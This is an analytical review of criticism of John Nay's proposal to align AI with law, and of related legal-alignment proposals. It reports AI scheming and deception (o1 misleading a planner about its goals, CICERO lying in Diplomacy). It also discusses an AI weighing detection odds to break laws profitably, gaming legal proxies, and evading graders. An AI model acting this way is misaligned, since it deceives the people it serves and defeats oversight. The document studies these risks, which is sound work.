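# Criticism and reception of the law-based AI alignment of John Nay and Norm Ai

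## Whether an AI that knows the law will follow it

John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, argues that AI systems should learn what people want from democratically made law. This proposal, known as law-informed AI, is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on human goals and values. The AI would learn those goals and values from legal texts, legal methods and the judgments of experts. Alignment researchers and legal scholars have debated the idea since 2022. A related dispute began in 2026 over a Delaware plan, which Norm Ai helped to develop, for companies run by AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

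Suppose an AI drives a delivery van on a road with a 60 mph limit. It understands the law if it can state the limit and predict how a court would treat a driver who broke it. It obeys the letter of the law if it never goes above 60. It obeys the spirit if it also slows down in fog, because the limit exists to keep people safe. Nay's proposal requires the AI to obey the spirit of the law. Most of the criticism is about whether an AI that understands the law will obey it, while most of Nay's argument is about understanding.

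### Understanding the law

In October 2022, Nay, posting as johnjnay (2022), put the case to alignment researchers in *AGI misalignment x-risk may be lower*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system about as capable as people in every area, and "x-risk" (existential risk) is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The post's first premise is that many arguments for expecting misaligned AGI depend on people being unable to give it a rich enough understanding of what individuals want and what society values. Its second is that an AGI that learns law will understand vague instructions and social values well enough that its actions will not take the world far from what people prefer.

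The premise about learning law combines a claim about what an AI understands with a claim about how it will behave, and a commenter under the post objected to inferring the second from the first. The commenter called the premise about misalignment arguments simply false, arguing that a capable system will work out what people want, and that the deadly difficulty is that by default it is very unlikely to care. Caring here means that what people want is part of the objective the system pursues, and not only part of its model of the world. A poker player, for example, understands that the other players want to keep their money but still tries to win it.

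Another commenter defended Nay. They agreed that getting an AGI to care about goals it understands may be the hardest part of alignment, but thought Nay had described the literature fairly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks and colleagues, treats encoding human goals and getting a system to internalise them as separate difficulties. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 that a strong learning algorithm can exploit even a slight error in a stated goal. Nay was working on outer alignment (choosing the right objective), while the critic was worried about inner alignment (getting the trained system to adopt it). The defender was glad to see people working on both. This is a fair defence of Nay's research programme, but it supports the conclusion about extinction risk less strongly, because an AGI that has not adopted its well-specified objective is still dangerous.

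Nay condensed the claim into an inequality. Writing X for an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, it is:

P(X | AGI that understands democratic law) < P(X | AGI)

The bar means "given". A commenter granted that this was technically true but thought the difference was tiny, because any AGI is highly likely to understand democratic laws anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10% if the AGI understands law and 20% if it does not, and that 95% of AGIs would come to understand law without any special effort. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%. A programme that guaranteed legal understanding would reduce the risk to 10%, which is half a percentage point lower.

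The gain in that calculation is the share of AGIs that would otherwise fail to understand law (5%) multiplied by the reduction in risk from understanding it (ten percentage points). The commenter who called the gain tiny was objecting to the share, while the one who raised caring was in effect objecting to the reduction. If understanding without caring changes nothing, the risk is 20% either way, and there is no gain even if no AGI would learn law by itself. Understanding could also raise the risk, since an AGI that knows the law well but is indifferent to it is better placed to get around it. And the inequality only compares groups of AGIs, so it doesn't establish that understanding law causes the lower risk. If careful developers tend to build legally literate systems, the inequality could hold because of their care.

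Nay's answer in the thread was mainly about the share. Rules that name the exact conduct required, such as a speed limit, are already fairly legible to AI, Nay argued. Legal standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leave more to judgement and are harder, and much of legal practice exists only in the heads of experts. Putting it into a form that a computer can use will take a lot of work. After that, people would still have to verify what the AGI had understood, and to make sure that humans alone went on making the law. So Nay amended the inequality:

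P(X | AGI understands democratic law, only humans make that law, and humans have checked the AGI's understanding) < P(X | AGI)

This is a more substantial claim, because far fewer AGIs would meet all the conditions by default. If only 30% would, and the risks stay at 10% and 20% (invented figures again), the overall risk is 17%, and guaranteeing the conditions would lower it by seven points. But the ten-point difference is still an assumption, and the added conditions do little to support it. Human lawmaking stops an AI from rewriting the law to suit itself, which matters mainly if the AI follows the law. Checking that an AGI understands the law doesn't show whether it will follow it.

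Progress in language models since 2022 has strengthened the "tiny gain" objection. One might have expected this from an argument made in a separate forum discussion of law-following AI, the related proposal that AI agents be designed to obey human laws. A commenter there argued that understanding law requires understanding language, and that a system that has learned language has already learned a good deal about what people want. The other participant replied that law has a different advantage, which is that it settles which statements have authority, so an AI need not rank competing statements about human values for itself. This seems right, and it is a reason to choose law as the thing an AI should follow, but it has no bearing on whether the AI will follow it.

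### The letter of the law and the "bad man"

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. gave the best-known description of someone who knows the law but does not care about it. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), he described a "bad man" who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to avoid paying money or going to jail. Such a man has as much reason as anyone to find out what the courts will do.

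Bryan Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, applied the figure to robots. The debate at the time was about trolley problems, in which a driverless car must choose whom to injure. A Mercedes-Benz executive had implied in 2016 that the company's cars would save their occupants rather than pedestrians, and after an outcry the company said that he had been misquoted. Casey thought that philosophers and engineers were both focusing on the wrong question, because profit-maximising firms will build machines that minimise liability, whatever the best moral theory is. He found this surprisingly good news, because ordinary citizens have a say in the liability rules and can push for rules that give even a bad robot reason to behave well.

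In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay (2025) cites Casey in arguing that companies want to limit their liability and so will choose AI that is less likely to break the law. Law-informed AI can therefore compete in the market where a morality-maximising AI might not. This argument has some merit, but expected liability is the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it. A firm can reduce it by complying, but also by hiding violations or arranging its conduct so that no rule quite covers it.

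In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that runs part of a company's business could earn the company $10 million by breaking the law. The fine is $50 million and the chance of detection is 5%, so the expected fine is $2.5 million and breaking the law pays. The table shows how the calculation changes with the size of the fine and the chance of detection.

| Penalty on detection | Chance of detection | Expected cost | Net gain from the violation |
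|---|---|---|---|
| $50m fine | 5% | $2.5m | $7.5m |
| Loss of the $10m gain | 5% | $0.5m | $9.5m |
| Loss of the gain and a $50m fine | 5% | $3m | $7m |
| $50m fine | 20% | $10m | nil |
| $200m fine | 5% | $10m | nil |

Casey's citizens would have to quadruple either the fine or the rate of detection just to make the company indifferent.

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), Jack Boeglin favours law-based alignment but expects an AI to avoid punishable conduct only if the negative reward for misbehaving outweighs the positive reward. Boeglin suggests that developers borrow from civil remedies such as disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer hand over the gain, and punitive damages, which leave the wrongdoer worse off than before. Disgorgement alone does not deter unless detection is certain, as the table's second line shows.

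Developers have an advantage over regulators because they can set any penalty they like during training and can watch a simulated agent more closely than any agency watches a company. If their graders catch 90% of violations, a $50 million fine has an expected cost of $45 million, and the violation no longer pays. But the 10% that the graders miss earn their full reward, so training makes violations of that sort more likely. The system may learn to avoid only the violations that graders notice.

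Nay places law-informed AI in the tradition of Holmes's predictive theory, on which knowing the law means being able to predict what courts will do. The AI might predict how a court would rule with all the facts in front of it. In the invented case, it would then predict that the court would find the conduct illegal, and the 5% would be irrelevant. Or it might predict what will actually happen to the company, which is an expected bill of $2.5 million. Holmes's bad man cares only about the bill. Nay's proposal allows both predictions. The AI is to learn standards from judicial opinions, which are rulings on facts. But Nay also counts the empirical consequences of violating the law as data for the AI, and an AI trained on those could learn where enforcement is weak. A designer could leave out the enforcement data and use only rulings to teach the AI law, but a capable system could probably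 still estimate the odds of detection from other things it had read.

Nay's more direct reply is to set enforcement aside and leave punishment of AI systems or their makers out of the proposal. The AI would read contracts as guides to what people owe one another, not as a party seeking an advantage would, and Nay expects that the parties would then stop calculating whether breach is more profitable than performance. In the invented case, removing the fine makes matters worse, because it raises the value of the violation from $7.5 million to $10 million. Removing enforcement ends the calculation only for a system that already has some other reason to keep its obligations, so Nay's reply assumes the caring that the forum critic said would be missing.

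Casey's essay is persuasive about the commercial pressure on developers. But it is explicitly limited to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific applications, and each of its robots has a firm behind it with money to lose. It does not follow that an AGI with aims of its own would weigh fines in the same way. Boeglin adds that the economist's "rational actor", who responds optimally to incentives, may be at least as realistic a model of AI as of people.

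### The spirit of the law

Nay's main answer to loophole-seeking is that AI should learn the spirit of the law, largely through standards. A rule such as "do not exceed 60 mph" fails in cases its author did not foresee. In Nay's example, a driver who sticks to the limit gets a passenger to hospital too late. A standard such as "drive reasonably" allows for driving faster in an emergency and slower in fog. Since nobody can list every situation in advance, Nay wants AI to learn what "reasonable" means from the long record of how it has been applied, and to apply it to situations that no legislator imagined.

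Standards do close one kind of loophole. If a statute forbids dumping waste into a river, its wording may not cover an AI that dumps waste into a dry channel that floods into the river every spring. A duty to take reasonable care to keep waste out of the water clearly would cover this, and an AI that understood the standard well would see that.

An agent can understand what a legal standard requires without being motivated to follow it. Holmes's bad man can also learn how judges apply "reasonable", and phrasing the law as a standard does not make him more likely to be caught. It may make him less likely to be caught, because it is easier to prove that a van was doing 70 than that its driver was unreasonable. Vague terms also let a well-informed agent choose, to some extent, which reading to act on, so it can pick conduct for which it has a respectable defence.

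The same worry has a technical version. Nay argues that any reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour in training, is inevitably a proxy for what people want, and that AI systems find shortcuts through proxies. A learned model of "reasonable" is also a proxy, so a system that optimises hard against it will tend to find cases that the model would approve but a judge would reject. The 2025 article acknowledges near its end that "AI could find legal loopholes and aggressively exploit them", and leaves the problem to further research.

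Nay's most developed example of a standard is fiduciary duty, the obligation of a trustee or an investment adviser to put the client first. By default, any profit connected with a fiduciary relationship belongs to the client, so the fiduciary has little to gain from hiding it and good reason to disclose the opportunity and ask for consent. A developer who built this rule into an AI's training would weaken its incentive to cheat its own user. In the invented case, though, the user is the company, which receives the $10 million anyway, so loyalty does nothing to prevent the violation and may well encourage it.

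As Boeglin notes, agency law does not require an agent to do anything criminal or tortious. But this limit comes from the rest of the law, not from loyalty. Nay sees the problem too, and writes that an AI well aligned with a small group of people probably makes the wider world less safe, all else equal. The proposal therefore adds public law, which protects people outside the relationship. The fine in the table and the 5% odds are both part of public law.

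Another approach is to design the AI to avoid breaking the law, rather than to avoid the penalty. One forum suggestion was to have an AI estimate whether it will break the law, regardless of whether anyone would catch it. Where a law is ambiguous, the AI could consider several readings or predict how a judge would decide. Boeglin, drawing on work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, discusses giving a negative weight to actions that a community classes as sanctionable. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), who propose law-following AI, base a whole design for AI agents on obeying the law. If such a design worked, the 5% would no longer affect the agent's decision, and it would turn down the $10 million.

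These designs treat obedience as a separate component, with knowledge of the law as one of its inputs. That separation looks right, but it means accepting the critic's point that understanding the law does not by itself make an AI obey it. Nay comes close to conceding this too. In the 2025 article, Nay writes that law can govern an AI more easily if the AI understands law, but adds the condition "holding goal directedness, dishonesty and power-seeking equal". Those are the traits that worried the forum critic.

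### Evidence from AI behaviour

Boeglin discusses two AI systems relevant to the gap between knowing a norm and following it. One is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta trained CICERO to be honest, but in Boeglin's reading, the reward for winning seems to have overcome that training. Boeglin suggests that CICERO might have stayed honest if it had received no reward for winning through deception. This applies disgorgement to a game, and it works only if someone detects the deception.

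The other system is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, which schemed to convince an urban planner that it shared the planner's sustainability goals when it did not. Boeglin argues that if o1 had checked its scheme against the duties of a fiduciary, it would have seen that misrepresenting its objectives breached good faith and that its undisclosed conflict of interest breached loyalty. That may be true, but a model that was already deceiving the planner could have recognised the breaches and carried on, with a clearer idea of what to conceal. Boeglin's proposal is more careful than the example, because developers would both teach an AI its duties and reward it for complying with them.

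Neither case tests whether an AI obeys the law. Bluffing in Diplomacy is legal, and Boeglin's account of o1 does not indicate that anyone asked the model what duties a fiduciary has. The CICERO case is some evidence that a strong reward can override training towards a norm, but it cannot show how often an AI that knows a law will break it.

Tests of legal understanding would not show whether an AI will follow the law. Nay has proposed running an AI through very large numbers of simulated scenarios, which he compares to licensing financial advisers, except that simulations are cheap. But advisers who commit fraud have usually passed their licensing exams. Nay has also suggested looking inside neural networks for representations of legal concepts. Finding one for "fiduciary duty" would show that the model has the concept, but not that it will act on it, since a competent fraudster also has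 the concept.

An experiment to separate ignorance of the law from indifference to it would need to measure both in the same model. The experimenter would first ask the model which of a set of actions are lawful, then run it as an agent in settings where the unlawful actions are rewarded, varying the stated chance of detection. If the violations are mostly actions the model had wrongly called lawful, the problem is ignorance, and better legal training of the kind Nay proposes should help. If the model breaks laws it had correctly identified, and does so less often as the chance of detection rises, it is behaving like Holmes's bad man, and more legal knowledge might only make it better at calculating when a violation is worth the risk. A model that broke known laws at the same rate regardless of the chance of detection would be harder to deal with, because raising the penalties in the table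 would not change its behavior either.

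## Whether law says enough about what people value

### Harm that the law permits

An AI that reliably obeyed the law could still do a good deal of harm, because much harmful conduct is legal. A commenter on Nay's 2022 forum post wrote that it is not illegal to tell a lie or make a child cry, but an AI should understand that people object to both. The commenter liked much of the proposal and thought law gave a fuller picture of what an AI should value than its user's wishes alone. But the commenter thought Nay went too far in claiming that law is the only legitimate source of societal values for an AGI.

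Nay replied that there is definitely room for ethics outside the law, but only placed it between an AI and its user, who can choose an ethical framework for the AI to apply. Society-AI alignment, Nay's term for acting acceptably towards everyone an AI affects, is different because those people have never all agreed on a framework. They would need something like an elected council on AI ethics whose decisions they would all respect. In the 2025 article, Nay keeps this division, assigning contracts and legal standards to human-AI alignment and public law to society-AI alignment.

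This concession does not cover the commenter's examples very well, because the child is not the user, and the person who hears the lie often isn't either. Suppose a user has an AI assistant tell his brother, falsely, that their mother's birthday party is cancelled. The brother had no say in the assistant's ethical framework, and public law does not forbid the message. Nay added that an AI should try to predict the moral judgements of people it encounters. The assistant would then predict that the brother would be angry, but it would have no reason to weigh his anger against the user's instruction.

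Boeglin accepts that law is an incomplete guide, and that this would be a strong objection if AI systems were independent actors. But Boeglin expects most of them to act as someone's agent for the foreseeable future, and agency law guides agents even where no statute applies. An agent owes its principal (the person it acts for) loyalty and care, and should usually ask when an instruction is ambiguous.

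This reply works best when the person at risk is the user. Boeglin discusses a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after telling a Character.AI chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. The chatbot never pointed him to help or broke character. A human fiduciary would probably have had a duty to notice his condition and stop playing along. But that duty depends on the relationship, so it would guide a chatbot only if its developer had designed it to act as a fiduciary.

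In the birthday case, agency law does not help the brother. Agents often defer to their principals on ethical questions that the law leaves open, and Boeglin suggests that an AI might do the same, in which case the assistant would send the lie. Boeglin also suggests looking for the broader norm behind a legal rule. Courts use a drink-driving limit to decide when to convict, but the norm behind it is not to drive drunk, and an AI could follow that norm even when a driver is just under the limit. Similarly, fraud law might reflect a general norm against deceiving people. But the law punishes only some lies as fraud, and the AI would need its own moral view to decide whether that is because courts cannot police every lie or because small lies are acceptable.

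Deferring to the principal also becomes harder as agents do more by themselves. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a start-up founder whose AI agents research the market, design a prototype and prepare an investor pitch, with no human oversight after the first instructions. The agents still work for the founder, and a duty of loyalty could still shape what they do. But if one of them had to decide whether to pose as a customer to learn a rival's prices, and this were legal, it would have nobody to ask. Boeglin would let an AI act on its principal's predicted ethical views, but that means working out one person's values from limited evidence, which is the problem Nay hoped law would ease. Boeglin's reply therefore still settles whom a more independent agent should serve, but gives less guidance on what it should do where the law is silent.

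Lawful conduct can also be harmful at scale. Kolt warns that billions of AI agents could make rapid small decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. If a million assistants each book tables at three restaurants every Saturday and cancel two of them an hour before dinner, restaurants could lose much of their trade, even though each assistant has served its user loyally and broken no law.

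Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, conclude that obeying the law is necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Law encodes only a small subset of a community's values, so other methods have to supply the rest, such as concern for users' long-term wellbeing. This seems more defensible than Nay's claim that law is the only legitimate source of values, because it allows a rule against the birthday lie. But if the developer writes that rule, it will lack the democratic authority that made law attractive.

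Boeglin would set the minimum even lower. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, more than anyone can obey, so an AI could concentrate on those that carry meaningful sanctions and that officials regularly enforce. Laws that officials neglect would then do little to protect people.

### Law or ethics

Nay's main defence of law is that, though imperfect, it is better than ethics, the likely alternative. The critic who had objected that an AGI might understand people without caring about them also disputed this.

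| | Nay's case for law | The critic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | No unified ethical theory is precise enough to use, while law is usable now | Law has no such theory either, and democracies tend to use it to set limits within which people pursue their own values |
| Tests | Courts constantly test law, while ethics has no agreed test | The tests happen inside the legal system, where unjust power, such as disenfranchisement, bends them |
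| Precedent | Law has settled precedent and ethics does not | Precedent is often lacking, especially on new technology and between countries |
| Data | Law has masses of data on real situations | An AGI can draw on wider evidence, including law, fiction and direct observation |
| Authority | Government institutions give law legitimate authority | Imposition by a government does not necessarily make a law legitimate |
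| Revision | Lawmakers formally revise law as the will of citizens evolves | Law does not reflect that will accurately, and the will is not always good |

Nay's argument is stronger on tests and probably on precedent. Lawyers who disagree about whether an act is wrong can often agree about whether it is legal. In support, Boeglin points out that US appeals courts affirm over 90% of the district court decisions they review. That figure overstates the agreement, since appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions, but ethics has nothing comparable. These advantages make law easier to learn and to check, but they don't make it the right thing to learn, since chess also has clear rules and millions of recorded games.

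Nay acknowledged that his arguments depend on the premise that enactment by a democratic government makes a law legitimate. Even if it does, a legitimate law can be a poor record of what people value. Boeglin suggests that an AI could learn society's positive priorities from public spending, and might conclude that people value subsidies for local sports teams more than subsidies for graffiti collectives. But a stadium subsidy may reflect either voters' love of the team or its owners' influence, and an AI can't tell which from the budget alone.

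In another forum discussion, a commenter objected to Nay's description of law as "a computational engine that converts human values into legible directives". The commenter argued that legibility depends on the reader, and the readers of law are human. A sign that bans vehicles from a park works because people already know that it covers motorbikes and not toy cars. An AI that did not try to read the sign as people do could take the same words to mean something different. The commenter still thought legal records were a valuable yardstick for learning this unwritten knowledge, and saw the project as continuous with other attempts to learn human preferences. Nay largely agreed, but this view makes law one good source of evidence about values among several, which is close to the first critic's position.

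### Unjust laws

Boeglin answers the charge that law entrenches inequality by arguing for reforming the law for everyone rather than giving AI a different set of rules. Boeglin concedes that US democracy has shortcomings, including presidents who lose the national vote and an unelected Supreme Court, but thinks that rival theories have far weaker claims to legitimacy. Nay's 2022 post also recommended reform, by reducing regulatory capture and illegal lobbying, making judges and agencies more independent, and spreading democracy. A commenter agreed that these changes would help but doubted that they were a high-leverage way to reduce AI risk, since many people already work on improving governance.

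Reform takes time, and people have sometimes responded to a bad law by breaking it. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished those who helped people escape slavery. Congress passed it by ordinary procedure, and many people defied it. An AI that obeyed the law would have refused to help anyone escape. Kolt and colleagues argue that a robustly aligned AI would clearly not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. They also argue that some lawbreaking, such as certain acts of civil disobedience, is morally desirable, and that AI systems that never resisted the law might create worse problems.

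This is hard to reconcile with the claim that obeying the law is necessary. If an AI in 1850 should have broken the law, obedience was not a minimum condition of ethical conduct. Kolt and colleagues could avoid the contradiction by counting only laws that come from legitimate institutions, and much of their case for law rests on legitimacy. Nay could similarly say that the Act was not really democratic law, because enslaved people had no vote. But then somebody has to judge who must have a say in a legislature before its laws count, and that is a moral question the law in force cannot settle. Foreign nationals and future generations have no vote today, and the critic in the 2022 thread named both as groups that the will of citizens may serve badly.

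Kolt and colleagues are wary of letting an AI choose which laws to follow, since this could undermine the laws' equal application and eventually the rule of law. One response they consider is to align AI with international human rights where domestic law violates them. This would deal with laws that permit slavery, but it would help less with their subtler example, a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through elections, because such a law might not violate any recognised right.

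### Different laws in different places

The same critic objected that law differs between countries and even within them, and gave reproductive rights as an example. Nay granted that law differs between countries, but answered that a nation like the United States has a settled precedent at any given time.

The example is awkward for that answer. In June 2022, a few months before the exchange, the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a right to abortion since 1973, and left the matter largely to the states. Some states banned nearly all abortions while others protected access. The national precedent was settled, but it allowed the states to disagree. Americans' views on abortion did not change overnight, so the ruling is also evidence against treating changes in the law as changes in what citizens want. A defender could say that the Court had returned the question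 to elected legislatures. Even so, an AI that learned values from federal precedent would have recorded a sudden change in public values that had not occurred.

When an AI acts across borders, someone must also choose whose law it follows. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including the law of the place where the AI's servers, its developer, its user, or the people its actions affect are located. Suppose a user in a country that allows abortion asks an AI agent to order abortion pills for her sister, who lives in a country where supplying them is a crime. The developer is in a third country, which requires a doctor's prescription, and the servers are in a fourth, which bans the pills. The agent would place the order under the law of the user's country, seek a prescription first under the law of the developer's, and refuse under the law of the sister's or the servers'. All four countries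 may be democracies with settled precedent, so Nay's answer does not determine which country's law the agent should follow.

Server location may be the easiest of these to check, but it has little to do with anyone's values, and a company could move its servers to get the law it wanted. The sister's location is a better basis because the order affects her most, but using it would hold her to a law she may be trying to escape.

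Courts already have rules for such conflicts. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could apply them using location data, user agreements and up-to-date databases of local law. But countries have different versions of these rules, so a court in each sister's country could decide that its own law governs. It is also unclear whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose.

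Boeglin sees local variation partly as an advantage. Some governments, including European ones, worry that American AI will not reflect their values, and developers could tune a system to the law of each place. But some countries embrace discrimination by race, religion, sex or gender, and Boeglin is troubled that AI might internalise those values. Nay's restriction to democratic law avoids endorsing such regimes, but it doesn't settle what an AI should do when used in one. If the AI follows local law, it may help to enforce the discrimination. If it follows the law of its developer's country, it subjects people to rules they had no part in making, which is hard to defend on democratic grounds.

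### Slow law and AI lawmakers

Law also changes more slowly than technology. Kolt and colleagues say that the target of an AI aligned to law updates "automatically", because legislatures amend and repeal laws and courts reinterpret them. But they acknowledge that legal responses to new technology often come too late to be effective, which is known as the "pacing problem". Once the law does change, developers must update their systems, which is quicker if the AI consults a database than if it has to be retrained.

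Legal standards reduce the lag. Boeglin cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a US appeals court found it unreasonable for a tugboat to lack a radio, although carrying one was not yet common practice. The court did not need a new statute, because the duty of reasonable care already covered new equipment, but it ruled four years after the barges in the case had sunk.

An AI facing a new technology would therefore have to extrapolate from old cases. One forum commenter suggested testing this by leaving all decisions on some topic, or after some date, out of the training data and seeing how well the model predicts them. For example, a model trained only on rulings from before marine radio could try to predict the outcome of the tugboat case. Success would show that it could anticipate courts, though not necessarily legislatures, which can change the law's direction altogether.

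Nay's condition that only humans make the law limits how fast the law can change, because human institutions take time to deliberate. The condition covers agency rules, judicial opinions and enforcement as well as legislation. If a legislature needs three years to regulate a type of AI agent, and developers replace that type every six months, the statute will be six generations behind when it passes. Letting AI draft statutes and decide cases might make the law change faster, but it would violate Nay's condition. The faster AI develops, the harder it will be for humans alone to keep the law current.

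A commenter in 2022 saw a conflict between getting AI to understand the law and preventing it from shaping the law. The commenter argued that selling products such as contract review is the fastest way to build AI that understands law, but that this could eventually lead to AI writing laws that pursue the wrong objective or empower misaligned systems. The commenter also wondered whether it might still be best to expose these problems early and give legal technology companies a stake in solving them.

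Nay called this a great point and agreed that such companies improve AI's understanding of law but may also draw it into lawmaking. Nay asked for suggestions on where to draw the line between a tool that makes human lawmakers more efficient and an AI that does substantive lawmaking. As the founder of Norm Ai, Nay now has a commercial interest in the answer. The 2022 post drew a strict line, under which AI would have no significant part in drafting laws or contracts. A product that drafted most of a law firm's contracts would cross that line.

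Some governments have already brought AI into lawmaking. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used ChatGPT to draft a law about water meters in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates has indicated it plans to do something similar nationally, and that in early 2026 the US Department of Transportation was reportedly planning to write regulations with AI. Some US federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions. A defender of Nay could call the AI a tool as long as humans pass the laws and sign the opinions.

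But Kolt expects AI agents to gain influence in making and enforcing law while also being subject to it in practice. An agent that helped write cryptocurrency regulations, for example, might make them more lenient for agents like itself. Since developers are likely to build most agents on a handful of models, the same bias could affect both a statute and the court opinion that interprets it. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving consequential legal decisions to humans, which is close to Nay's rule. They add that this response may become less suitable as views of AI's place in society change.

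Law also becomes weaker evidence of human values when AI helps make it. Boeglin describes a 2024 case in which a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, used ChatGPT to help decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom discussed this in a published opinion, which is one of the kinds of text Nay wants AI to learn from. A later model could therefore learn what "landscaping" means partly from an earlier model. If courts and legislatures disclosed which passages came from AI, developers could leave those passages out of the training data, but then the AI would not know some of the laws it was supposed to follow.

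## Law as a duty on AI agents: other proposals and Delaware's AI-run companies

Nay's proposal uses law as information. An AI that has read the traffic laws, and the cases decided under them, can use them to work out what people expect of a driver. A designer could go further and make law a duty by building the AI to refuse to break those laws. A legislature could also give an AI-run entity legal standing, for example by letting an AI run a haulage company and letting people sue that company after one of its vans crashes.

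An argument for one of these does not establish the others. People can sue a company whether or not the AI that runs it knows any law. Developers can build an AI to obey the law without changing its legal status, and Kolt and colleagues state that their case for legal alignment does not require treating AI systems as legal persons. Their example is an AI that makes no fraudulent claims when marketing a product, whether or not fraud law applies to it.

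### Law-following AI

O'Keefe et al. argue in the *Fordham Law Review* (2025) that AI agents should have a duty to obey the law. In high-stakes settings such as government, they argue, developers should design agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to its principal only within the limits of those laws.

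Intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what its principal wants, does not set legal limits on what the AI will do. If a mayor tells an intent-aligned agent to search a rival's email without a warrant, the agent will do it, and better intent alignment makes it do so more reliably. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse or report unlawful orders, a check that would be lost if obedient software replaced them.

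In 2022, O'Keefe sketched a procedure that separates clearly illegal, possibly illegal and legal acts. The agent drops the clearly illegal acts and may go ahead with the legal ones. For a possibly illegal act, it needs some way to resolve the doubt, such as asking a lawyer or estimating how a court would rule. Both take a lot of resources at scale. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 doubtful acts a year, each with a 2% chance of being illegal. Going ahead with all of them would break the law 200 times on average, while having a lawyer spend five minutes on each would take more than 800 hours.

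Better legal understanding of the kind Nay wants would shrink the doubtful category, so his research would be useful to law-following AI. But Nay's AI learns from law what people value, which gives it some guidance even when all its options are lawful, whereas a law-following agent only needs to know which options the law forbids. O'Keefe et al. also want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly, while Nay leaves punishment of AI systems out of his proposal. As Kolt and colleagues point out, AI systems do not currently count as legal actors, so imposing these duties may require a change in their legal status. Even if a statute forbade AI agents to steal, developers would still have to build agents that obey it.

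### Legal reasoning and law as a coach

Nicholas Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) borrows the methods of law rather than its rules. Judges have to apply general words to cases nobody foresaw, and an AI trained on a written list of principles has much the same task. Suppose its principles tell it to be helpful and to avoid harm, and a user asks how many sleeping pills are dangerous. Caputo draws on two theories of judging. The AI could follow the one associated with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and compare the request with past cases, such as a question from a nurse or from somebody who had just mentioned despair. It could also look for the reading that best fits the moral principles behind its instructions as a whole, an approach associated with the legal scholar Ronald Dworkin.

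This approach avoids some of the criticism of Nay, because an AI can reason like a judge without adopting unjust laws. But it gives up the democratic origin that Nay values in law, since a company could write all the principles itself.

Boeglin argues that earlier writers mostly saw law as an umpire that calls a foul when an AI misbehaves, and neglected its role as a coach that gives the AI good conduct to imitate. In Boeglin's main example, a user tells ChatGPT to reserve the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for the night of May 30, 2027. The Indianapolis 500 is on that day, and the best Speedway hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000. An equally well-rated hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper.

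Law helps with several parts of this task. The rules on authority exclude bookings that the user has not authorised. The duty of loyalty rules out booking a worse room that earns OpenAI a higher commission. Methods of interpreting contracts help ChatGPT decide what "best" means, given the user's past bookings and ordinary commercial practice. Criminal law forbids blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, even if the user would not mind.

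The example also shows the difference between coaching and a bare duty. An agent that only avoided crimes would not blackmail anyone, but it would have no guidance in choosing between two lawful hotels. Boeglin's agent has some guidance, though not a complete answer. Paying $1,000 may be reasonable if the user wants to see the race, but probably isn't if the user is visiting an aunt. The agent could ask, but as Boeglin notes, the user will not always be available.

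Boeglin ranks Nay's *Law Informs Code*, which set out the proposal for law-informed AI, among the most notable attempts to model how law relates to alignment, alongside O'Keefe et al. and an earlier paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. Boeglin claims to give a more comprehensive account than any of them, with more concrete guidance on which legal concepts fit which alignment problems. The hotel example supports the claim about concrete guidance. The contrast between umpire and coach is fairer to O'Keefe et al. than to Nay, who had already proposed that AI learn from law as a body of worked examples.

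Kolt and colleagues divide the field into three research directions. One designs AI to comply with the content of legal rules, as O'Keefe et al. propose. Another adapts methods of legal interpretation to guide AI reasoning, as Caputo does. The third uses legal concepts as a blueprint for handling problems of trust and cooperation, and Boeglin's use of agency law seems to belong here. Nay's proposal has elements of all three, since it covers public law, legal reasoning and fiduciary duty. The survey cites Nay's 2022 work among the proposals that led to the field but does not assess it separately. O'Keefe, Caputo and Boeglin are all co-authors of the survey, so its support for their programmes is not independent.

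### Too many laws, and laws written for people

Anyone who builds a duty to obey the law into an AI has to decide which laws it covers. Boeglin's suggestion that AI attend mainly to laws with serious sanctions and regular enforcement has some merit, because patterns of enforcement are some evidence of which rules a community takes seriously. Legislatures often write rules that nobody expects officials to enforce to the letter. If traffic on the delivery van's road usually moves at 64 mph and the police ignore anything under 70, an AI that kept every van to 60 would be applying a stricter rule than drivers are used to.

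But a law may go unenforced for other reasons. US law punishes making biological weapons with up to life in prison, yet prosecutions are rare because hardly anyone tries. An AI that gave weight only to laws with both serious penalties and regular enforcement would neglect this one, which is among the most important for AI to obey. Price-fixing can also lead to prison, but the companies involved keep it secret and many are never caught. An AI that took the lack of enforcement as a sign that the law was unimportant would be reasoning like Holmes's bad man.

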